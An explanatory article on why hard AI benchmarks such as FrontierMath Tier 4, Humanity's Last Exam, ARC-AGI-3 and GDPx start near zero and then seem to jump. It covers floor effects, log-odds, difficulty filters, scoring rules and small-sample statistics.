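# Floor effects in hard AI benchmarks and apparent sudden jumps in capability

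## What a benchmark score measures, and where its scale ends

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Some benchmarks are so hard that the best models score close to zero when they come out, and on some of these the scores then climb very fast. For example, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

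A benchmark score is the share of a particular list of problems that a model solves, not an amount of ability. A nearly twentyfold rise in mathematics scores over fourteen months therefore doesn't show that AI models became nearly twenty times better at mathematics. To interpret a sudden rise, we need to know how the score changes with ability.

### From items to a percentage

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the items in FrontierMath's Tier 4. Each spent some weeks on a short piece of research in their own field, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. The model can run Python code while it works, and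 it submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, so a model that nearly solves a problem scores the same as one that made no progress on it.

The percentage score is then the number of points divided by the number of items. Tier 4 now has 43 items. Epoch AI has published two of them and scores models on the other 41, so 40 correct answers give a score of 97.6%. At launch the scored set had 48 items, each worth about two percentage points. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the best score on announcement day as 6.25%, or three items out of 48, by OpenAI's o4-mini. That differs from "about 5%" by less than one item.

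With so few problems, it matters which run one looks at and how one counts. In Epoch AI's post *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the benchmark's first months, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, or 13%. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so its score is 17% if a model gets credit for every problem it solves in either run.

Researchers care about those 48 problems as evidence of an underlying ability, which they must infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. This ability is probably not a single quantity. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical framework that uses one number to represent everything a model can do. They write that reality is "of course" not like that, and they chose the assumption because it was the simplest one to try. Even within mathematics, the ranking of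 models can depend on which problems are used. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an informal post that its author warns is unvetted, notes that one of Google's Gemini 3 models led on FrontierMath's easier tiers while another led on Tier 4. Below, "ability" means whatever a given benchmark is meant to measure.

A percentage score stops at 0 and 100 because a model cannot solve fewer than none of the items or more than all of them, but ability has no such limits. A model can score near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of another with no change in its ability. In the same weeks that Astra nearly finished Tier 4, it attempted FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems that each require a complete, software-verifiable proof. It solved two, according to 量子位.

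### Floor effects and ceiling effects

Suppose a school gives a university calculus exam to a class of ten-year-olds and a class of twelve-year-olds, and both classes score zero. The twelve-year-olds know much more mathematics, but not enough to answer any of the questions, so the marks don't show the difference between the classes. This is called a floor effect, and it happens on AI benchmarks when models of different ability all score at or near the lowest possible score.

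Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. When FrontierMath's Tier 4 came out, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported 0% for Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1, models from three companies. These scores don't show whether the models were close in mathematical ability or far apart.

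A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. If the school gives its calculus exam to mathematics undergraduates and their professors, nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, and the marks don't distinguish the two groups. For AI models, Ho and colleagues give the example of WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning. They expect the strongest settings of OpenAI's o1 and o3 to do about equally well on it because both would "likely ace" it. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once its best scores have reached the ceiling. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Tier 4 saturated, with the score rounded up to 98%. Epoch AI also called the tier saturated, but, as 量子位 explains, it meant that every item had now been solved at least once, counting all runs of all models. Astra missed one item in its own scored run, but it had solved the last problem that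 no earlier model had.

A benchmark's floor can be above 0% and its ceiling below 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random gets about 25%, which is the test's floor. If a benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, it will mark some correct answers wrong, so even a perfect model will score below 100%. Ho and colleagues mention both complications. Guessing has little effect on FrontierMath scores, since the answers are often large integers or algebraic expressions. But the benchmark did contain mistakes, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

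### Log-odds

Near the floor and the ceiling, a small change in the percentage can reflect a large change in ability. Statisticians commonly use log-odds to stretch out the ends of the scale. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the odds are p/(1−p), the number of correct answers for each incorrect one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Score | Correct to incorrect | Log-odds |
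|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.6 |

A benchmark score that rises from 1% to 10% gains nine percentage points, and one that rises from 10% to 50% gains forty. In log-odds, however, the first gain is slightly larger (2.4 versus 2.2).

If score depends on ability through a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, then equal steps in ability produce equal steps in log-odds. Log-odds are a better scale than percentages only to the extent that this curve fits the benchmark, and it may fit a small set of unusual problems badly.

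Log-odds are also unreliable near 0% and 100%. A score of 0% has no finite log-odds, so converting the zeros of the two classes of children cannot recover information that the exam never collected. Close to either end, a single item can change the log-odds a lot. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the model family before Astra, gives 72.5% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the corrected Tier 4, and Astra scored 97.6%. The two successive gains look similar in percentage points, 10.5 and 14.6, but in log-odds the second is more than three times as large, about 2.1 compared with 0.6. If Astra had missed one more of the 41 problems, its gain would have shrunk to about 1.4. Anyone who quotes log-odds for a nearly saturated benchmark should therefore say how many items account for the last few percentage points.

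### What a sudden rise could mean

Suppose a school sets the same calculus exam to the same class every year. The pupils score zero at ages ten, twelve and fourteen, and then their average rises from 3% to 80% within two years. Three different explanations would produce the same graph. The pupils may have learned much faster in those two years than before. They may have learned at an even pace all along, but because the exam tested only calculus, their progress didn't show until they reached it. Or someone may have altered the exam or started to allow calculators.

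For AI models, a jump in ability would mean that progress sped up, for instance because developers found a much better way to train models to reason. Lizka's post shows why the score alone rarely establishes this. The original three tiers of FrontierMath had 300 problems, so a 20-point jump means the new model solved 60 more problems than the previous one. A new training method may have made the model a far better mathematician, or the 60 problems may have had a lot in common and the model learned the one skill it had lacked for all of them. Someone has to examine the problems to find out which explanation is right.

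A benchmark score can rise unevenly even when ability grows steadily and the pace of research doesn't change. The same gain in ability can add more points in some parts of the range than in others, depending on which items the benchmark's makers happened to include. If many problems are about equally difficult, a model that slightly passes that difficulty gains many points at once, and the next model, which improves by just as much, may gain hardly any. Lizka concludes that most benchmark scores are useful for loosely ranking models and little else, so the shape of a score curve can't show speed-ups or slowdowns unless the units are natural ones. This probably goes too far, because the distortion at the floor and the ceiling is at least partly predictable and researchers can try to correct for it, but it is a fair warning about graphs of raw percentages.

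Changes to the test are the easiest explanation to check, and they are more common than outsiders might expect. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI's page for the original set, includes a changelog. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly hitting the old limit (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). In January 2026 it found that its grader had been mishandling one problem. After re-grading, five model configurations, including GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, gained credit for answers they had given earlier, so their scores rose without any change to the models.

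The software around a model during a test, its harness, can matter even more. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot use. A graph comparing an older model's score on the neutral harness with a newer model's score on the Provider Adapter would show a jump caused partly by the change of harness.

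These explanations can all be true at once, and at least one certainly is for Tier 4, because the 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the problem set, with different token budgets. The corrections to the problem set probably matter little at the bottom of the rise, since a model that could not have solved a problem would have missed it even with the right answer key. They matter more at the top, because a model as strong as Astra would have lost points for correct answers on the uncorrected set. But the climb from GPT-5.5's 72.5% to Astra's 97.6% took place entirely on the corrected version, so the corrections explain none of those 25 points. The scores don't show whether the models improved unusually fast in that stretch, or improved at their usual rate across a range of difficulty where this benchmark had many items.

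### Rises over time and rises with model size

The graphs in this debate use one of two horizontal axes, and people often confuse them. The more familiar one is time, with the best benchmark score plotted against model release dates, as in the rise from 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The other is model size, which researchers measure by the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) or the amount of computation used in training.

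Graphs of scores against model size are usually meant to show what happens when a developer trains a larger version of the same kind of model and keeps as much else as possible the same. On a graph against time, a company may have changed the model's size, training data and training method, the tools it can use and the amount of text it may write before answering, all between one release and the next. Such a graph also has to put models released together on the same date, even if their scores differ. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, which it distinguishes by capability and price, and reported scores of 83%, 68.3% and 58.5% for them on the corrected Tier 4.

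Ho and colleagues observe that benchmark scores tend to follow a roughly S-shaped curve whether plotted against time or model size, which helps explain why people confuse the two graphs. But a steep stretch on one does not imply a steep stretch on the other. If developers increased training computation a hundredfold in one year, the score could rise steeply over time but gently with size. If they instead crossed a sharp size threshold in very small steps over successive releases, the score would rise gradually over time.

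The dispute over "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, is about whether testing small models could have predicted what a large model can do. Tier 4's results over fourteen months, however dramatic, are ordered by date rather than model size, so they do not answer that question.

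## Why new benchmarks start near zero

FrontierMath's Tier 4 opened at about 5%. Other hard benchmarks also started low, with the best models scoring under 10% on Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, under 2% on the original FrontierMath problems in late 2024, and under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. A benchmark's starting score depends on what the models can do, which items the makers include, and what a model must do to earn a point. The makers of these benchmarks got low starting scores in different ways, which affects how to interpret a later rise.

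### The difficulty filter of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of questions with definite answers in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About 80% of the questions use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a completely correct final answer. The rest are multiple choice with five or more options.

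*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) selected questions mainly with a difficulty filter, which admitted a question only if current models failed it. Before contributors submitted a question, the organisers' software tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with the contributor's.

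An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because a model can pick the right option by luck. (The main text of the paper words this differently: the models must on average do worse than random guessing. For a text question with five options the two rules agree, since one correct answer out of six is 17% and guessing gives 20%. For an image question one correct answer out of four is 25%, so the same question could pass one rule and fail the other.)

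The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts at this stage, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Human reviewers with graduate degrees then checked those questions, because a model can fail a question that doesn't test any advanced knowledge. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question and suggested changes. In the second, the organisers and their best reviewers picked the final set. The first release had 3,000 questions, and a later edition has 2,500. As an incentive, the organisers offered contributors $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for any accepted question.

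The reviewers didn't have to check a contributor's answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. This is a bigger weakness than in an ordinary exam because questions with wrong answers are more likely to pass the filter. A model that answers such a question correctly is counted as having failed. If, hypothetically, 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers, nearly all of those 2,100 would have passed the filter and made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

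The first preprint, from January 2025, gives these launch scores on the 3,000-question edition:

| Model | Score | Part of the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.8% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.2% | No |
| o1 | 9.1% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 9.4% | No |

### Why the filtered models still score above zero

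o1 scored 9% even though a question generally had to stump it to be included, partly because of the exception for multiple-choice questions and partly because of guessing. Multiple-choice questions make up a fifth of the exam, and a random guess at one succeeds at most a fifth of the time, so guessing could add up to four percentage points to a model's total. GPT-4o's total was lower than that, at 3.3%. Phan and colleagues note, though, that models can do worse than chance on multiple-choice questions, which makes sense if the filter tends to select questions with a tempting wrong option.

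The other reason is that models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The filter removes questions that a model happened to answer correctly and keeps questions that the model can often answer but happened to miss.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 exact-match questions. Current models never solve 5,000 of them and solve each of the others on 30% of attempts, so they would score 15% on the whole pool. The organisers run five independent attempts at each question and discard every question that any attempt gets right. (Humanity's Last Exam used four or six attempts, depending on the question.) All 5,000 questions the models never solve remain. Each of the others remains only if all five attempts miss, which has a probability of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so about 840 of them are left.

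| | Never solved | Solved 30% of the time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15% |
| After the filter | 5,000 | about 840 | 4.3% |

The models failed every attempt at the surviving questions during filtering. When the same models try those questions again, they solve 30% of the 840, which is about 252 of all 5,840, or 4.3%. So we should expect a score of a few percent even from models that have not improved since the filtering. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero "are not strongly indicative of progress".

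The models are equally able in both rows of the table. The filter cut their score by more than two thirds because it raised the share of impossible questions from half to 86%.

Now suppose a better model solves 80% of the middling questions and 10% of the ones that used to be impossible. It scores 45% on the unfiltered pool, three times the older models' score, and 20% on the filtered set, nearly five times their score. The gain in percentage points is smaller on the filtered set (16, compared with 30). A headline about a fivefold improvement would be roughly accurate for the filtered set but would overstate the improvement on the full pool of questions that experts originally wrote.

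Contributors could also revise a question and try again, which weakens the filter. Phan and colleagues encouraged them to change a question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the example, a middling question has a 17% chance of getting through once. If its author tries four equally hard versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 52%. The total of 70,000 attempts doesn't separate first tries from later ones, but more retries would mean that more questions in the exam got in by luck.

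### Models inside and outside the filter

A filter can also change the ranking of models, because it puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. In an extreme case, two models each solve 1,500 of 10,000 questions, including 500 that both solve, and each model always gives the same answer to the same question. If the organisers filter with only the first model, they remove the 1,500 questions it solves and keep 8,500. The first model then scores zero, while the second solves 1,000 of the remaining questions and scores 11.8%.

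Real models fall somewhere between this case and the previous one. If models miss questions mainly through bad luck, a filter lowers the scores of the models used in it and of other models about equally. But if they miss questions because each model lacks particular knowledge, the models not used in the filter have an advantage.

The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam don't show how large an advantage models had if they weren't used to screen its questions. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used, scored 9.4% on the text questions to o1's 8.9%. That is a lead of about 14 questions, and the filter alone could explain a gap of that size. But Grok 2, which also wasn't used, scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were, so the advantage wasn't large enough to put every unused model ahead of the screening models. The filter may have hurt OpenAI's scores the most, since OpenAI made four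 of the six models that screened text questions.

Any model released after the filter has the same advantage. If a benchmark's first chart shows mostly models used to filter its questions, a new model may score a few points higher just because it wasn't used to remove any. When scores are near zero, those few points can look like a doubling. Comparisons among later models are fairer, since none of them were used in the filter.

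### Problems that experts make hard

Models started near zero on FrontierMath mainly because the mathematics is hard. For the original set, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems whose answers a program could check. Epoch AI wanted anyone who hadn't done most of the mathematics to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. The mathematicians rated each problem by how much background it requires, how many hours an expert would need to find the key idea, and how many more to carry out the solution. Every leading model that Epoch AI tested at launch scored under 2%.

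FrontierMath's floor is very close to zero because its guessing rule limits the chance of guessing an answer correctly to 1%, and the chance is far smaller when the answer is a long integer. On Humanity's Last Exam, guessing could yield up to four percentage points from the multiple-choice questions alone. FrontierMath's rule doesn't ensure that a model understands the problem, though. A model can compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and submit the right number without any proof, and still get full credit.

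When experts set the difficulty, a problem's inclusion doesn't depend on whether one particular model happened to fail it, so the ranking problem mostly goes away. The benchmark's makers also have less control over the launch score, because mathematicians are judging what is hard for mathematicians. A problem that takes a person days because it depends on an obscure theorem may be easy for a model trained on text containing that theorem. A strict filter almost guarantees a score near the floor, but FrontierMath's score could have been higher than it was. Its score of under 2% is therefore somewhat better evidence about the models of 2024, although the problem writers knew roughly what those models could do.

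### A scoring rule that shrinks partial success

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are low partly because of how they are calculated. The benchmark consists of small interactive games, each with several levels and no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human reference player needed by the number the model took, then squaring the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the model took 20, the model gets 25% for the level. If the model took 100, it gets 1%. A level the model doesn't finish scores zero, and a cap limits how much a model can gain by using fewer actions than the human.

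A level's weight within a game is proportional to its number, so the second level counts twice as much as the first and the third counts three times as much. The final score is the average over all games.

For example, suppose a model finishes the first two levels of a five-level game, taking twice as many actions as the human on both.

| Rule | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Share of levels finished | 40% |
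| The same, with later levels weighted more | 20% |
| The same, with credit in proportion to efficiency | 10% |
| The same, with efficiency squared (the actual rule) | 5% |

The rule pushes scores for partial success toward zero, by a factor of eight in this example. It can't fully explain the launch scores, because a model that finishes no levels scores zero under all four rules. An average below 1% could mean that models finished almost nothing, or that they finished a fair number of early levels very inefficiently. Telling these apart requires a count of finished levels.

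There is a good argument for counting actions. The benchmark is supposed to measure how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game, and a program that tries every possible move will eventually get through some levels. If efficiency is part of the ability being measured, an inefficient player should score low. The squaring is harder to defend because, on any single level, it changes the gaps between the models' scores but not their order. Going from five times the human's number of actions to twice as many adds 21 points, while going from twice as many to parity adds 75.

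### Long tasks and all-or-nothing marks

Newer benchmarks give models whole pieces of professional work instead of questions. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, published one called GDPx on 2 November 2026. *GDPx* covers eleven fields where Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. It has 206 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*.

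The tasks are long and the materials are messy. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* gives a default limit of eight hours per task and describes a finance task in which a private equity fund buys roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

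According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, Opus 5.5's 12% is an average over three attempts and eleven equally weighted fields, some graded pass-or-fail and others on a continuous scale. Several news reports wrongly describe it as the share of tasks the model completed. Opus 5.5 scored zero in two fields, so it must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine. Difficulty isn't the only cause of low scores. Kan and colleagues say that safety classifiers lowered the totals of Opus 5.5 and Astra by blocking work on dangerous subjects in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Astra ranks first when those three fields are excluded.

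BankerToolBench shows the effect of all-or-nothing grading more clearly than GDPx, which mixes two kinds of grading. It has 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do, which took human bankers five hours each on average. Bankers wrote a checklist for each task, with about 150 criteria on average. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready for client* reports that GPT-5.4, the best model in the test, met slightly more than half of the criteria. Bankers would have accepted 16% of its outputs as a useful starting point. It met all of the most important criteria on 2% of the tasks, and none of its outputs were ready to send to a client. The same outputs therefore score anywhere from zero to just over 50%, depending on the grading rule.

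New benchmarks start near zero because a long task gives a model many chances to fail. A model that meets each of 150 independent criteria 98% of the time will meet all of them on only about 5% of tasks. Real criteria aren't independent, since one wrong number in a spreadsheet can make a model fail twenty of them at once, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 98%.

In an example the evaluation company Artificial Analysis published for its document-reading test, an answer about the genetics of a connective-tissue disorder met 90.9% of the criteria but counted as a fail. In the company's AA-Briefcase benchmark, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on individual criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

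All-or-nothing marking is sometimes the right choice. A financial model with one wrong formula may be useless to a client, so a score of 99% would be misleading. But an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero while an AI system gets much better at the individual parts of the task.

### Why designers want a low start, and how others report it

Researchers build such hard tests mainly because the older ones are no longer much use for comparing the best models. Phan and colleagues point out that models had passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of general academic knowledge. They also expected scores on their own exam to rise quickly. They reported scores under 10%, but thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. A benchmark on which models start at 40% might be useful for only a few months.

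Cost is another reason to leave out easy tasks. Running Opus 5.5 on GDPx cost about $51 per task, according to menow.fr, and a task that every leading model can do costs just as much to run as one on which their results differ. Kan and colleagues describe the difficulty of writing tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time and that are "hard for the right reasons", so they were evidently aiming for a target range.

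A benchmark made only of items that today's models fail is nearly useless for comparing those models. A benchmark with easy, medium and very hard items could measure both weak and strong models, and its makers could still add harder items later.

The main objection is to reporting the low score as a discovery about AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* says in its abstract that low accuracy on the benchmark highlights "a significant gap" between models and human experts. Its results section says that the low scores are "partially by design", because the organisers removed the questions that models could answer. Both statements are defensible, but this filtering means that the size of the score doesn't show how large the gap is. The reviewers' instructions further weaken the link between the score and the gap, since they allowed trivia, as well as questions below graduate level if the models got them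 wrong.

Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* has 1,100 questions in finance and law, including a "hard subset" of the 550 most challenging. The company reports that the best models score under 0.40 on this subset and concludes that there is "substantial room for improvement". There probably is, but scores on the hardest half of any test will be lower than on the whole test. Kan and colleagues call GDPx "a true frontier-level benchmark" and cite the best model's score of 12% as evidence. Under30CEO then presents that score to company founders as a humbling result and a reason to keep humans checking the work.

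The strength of the objection depends on how the makers chose the tasks. If someone had drawn tasks at random from junior bankers' work and no output had been fit to send to clients, the result would be real evidence of what bankers can delegate, because the clients' standard doesn't depend on the benchmark. The Decoder's headline about AA-Briefcase, *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, is fair to the extent that the tasks resemble ordinary office projects. The makers of a filtered benchmark choose tasks that current models do badly on, so a low score mostly confirms that the filter worked.

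Humanity's Last Exam does show that, as of January 2025, there were a few thousand questions with supposedly known answers that the best models usually got wrong. But contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write such questions, and over 80% were screened out because at least one of a handful of models from 2024 got the answer. Some attempts were surely careless or repeats, so this figure doesn't measure ability either. Still, most attempts failed even though the contributors were mostly academics trying to beat the models, with money and co-authorship on offer.

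## What a score near zero hides

A model that solves none of a benchmark's problems may be unable to solve problems of that kind, or it may be able to solve one in thirty and have been unlucky. If a model attempts 50 problems and its true success rate is p, it fails each one with probability 1−p and all 50 with probability (1−p)^50. That probability drops to 5% when p is 1−0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. A model with a true rate of 8% would score zero less than 2% of the time, so a zero is good evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a true rate of 3% would score zero more than a fifth of the time, the same score as a model that can solve nothing.

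The bound depends only on the number of attempts. A good approximation is three divided by that number.

| Problems attempted, none solved | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% |

Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 scored zero on FrontierMath's Tier 4 at launch, but each could have had a true solve rate of up to about 6%, close to the score of the leader, o4-mini. If o4-mini and one of these models were equally able and solved three problems between them, o4-mini would solve all three problems about 12% of the time.

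These calculations treat the problems as a random sample from a larger supply of similar ones. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between estimating an AI agent's performance on a fixed benchmark and estimating its performance on the wider population of tasks. Rerunning the model on the same 50 problems improves the first estimate, but improving the second much requires more problems. The calculations also assume that the failures are unrelated. If a token limit cuts off every answer before the model submits it, a score of zero is not evidence about the model's ability.

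### Small differences near zero

Scores slightly above zero aren't much more informative. If one model solves 1 of 50 problems and its successor solves 3, the score has tripled, but the difference could easily be chance. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, two equally able models would differ by at least this much 62% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6% for the first model and from 1.3% to 16.5% for the second. A benchmark needs roughly 400 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 6%.

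Even a large gap between scores can be inconclusive on a small test. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the ones it couldn't. The 30-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant.

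A model's score also varies from run to run. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of five problems and no chance of solving the other 45. In any one run, it has a 59% chance of scoring 0%, a 33% chance of scoring 2%, and an 8% chance of scoring 4% or more. Its developer could run it twice and mistake a chance difference in scores for an improvement. GPT-5 Pro's two runs on Tier 4 show that real models vary in this way.

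Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so the sampling error on a score around 4% is less than one percentage point either way. Phan and colleagues' warning about small changes near zero still applies, and they call the models' true floor on the exam an open question. Scores can also move for reasons other than sampling error. The first preprint of their paper put o1 at 9.1% and GPT-4o at 3.3%. A later edition put them at 8.0% and 2.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The organisers had revised the set of questions in the meantime, and presumably none of the models had become better or worse.

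### The guessing baseline

Random guessing would earn up to 4.8% on the later edition of Humanity's Last Exam, where 24% of the questions are multiple choice. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that, so someone who knew nothing could have matched them by guessing.

A common correction for guessing converts a score s to (s−g)/(1−g), where g is the score expected from random guessing. On a four-option test, g is 25%, so a score of 28% becomes 4%. This correction removes the average effect of luck but not its variation. On 50 four-option questions, a random guesser gets 16 or more right (at least 32%) about one time in six, so a few correct answers on such a test are poor evidence of ability. On FrontierMath, a single correct answer is nearly always more than luck, though it may not come from the intended reasoning. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem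 that no model had solved before, but Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests it had found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

### Partial credit

The most direct way to detect progress while the main score is still near zero is to give credit for parts of a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. If AISI had counted only full completions, every earlier model would have scored zero. But it also counted steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, had averaged 16.

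The step counts are also better evidence than the completion counts that Mythos Preview was the stronger model. If the two models were equally able and finished the range three times between them, all three completions would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, but its true completion rate could still have been as high as 26%. Counting steps scores each attempt from 0 to 32 instead of as a pass or a fail, so ten attempts provide much more information. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps.

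But an average of 16 steps doesn't mean that a model is halfway to finishing, because the steps may not be equally hard. When steps must be done in sequence, a model that is stuck on one also gets no credit for later ones it could have done. On AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which is about the systems that run industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI notes that this doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at the industrial part. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step range in 6 of 10.

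Step counts also depend on how many tokens the model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models were still making progress at that limit. Comparing two models' average step counts is fair only if both had the same token budget.

### Repeated attempts

Researchers can let a model try the whole task many times instead of giving credit for parts of it, which reveals success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure called PassUntil. The model answers the same question repeatedly, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ, and a program checks each answer until a fixed number, usually one or two, are correct. If the model needed K attempts to reach r successes, its estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues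 allowed up to about 100,000 attempts per question, so they could detect a success rate of one in 100,000.

They tested the procedure on two series of small language models they had trained, with 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. They derived a formula for the success rate, exp(−cN^−α), from the observation that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model grows. Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants they fit to the data. Under this formula, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor each time the model doubles in size. If one doubling halves it from 11.5 to 5.8, for instance, the success rate rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 1,000. Both models would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions and one attempt at each.

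Hu and colleagues fitted the formula question by question to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, then used it to predict the largest model's results. For questions too hard for the smaller models, they estimated the success rate from the probability each model gave to the correct answer.

| Test | Predicted | Measured | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (models trained on code) | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
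| Writing code (models trained on code and text) | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% in the abstract was the best of the four results. The others are still impressive for success rates this low, but the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one, so the prediction was a short extrapolation.

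The procedure has other limits. It needs tasks with a guessing baseline of zero, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it". It also has a floor, despite the "infinite resolution" in the paper's title. On three of eight further tasks, the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rose faster than the formula allows, and Hu and colleagues say they can fit curves to such tasks but can't yet predict them. Finally, 100,000 attempts are affordable for short answers from small models, but Claude Opus 5.5 cost roughly $51 per task on GDPx, the benchmark of professional work. At that rate, 100,000 attempts at a single task would cost more than $5 million.

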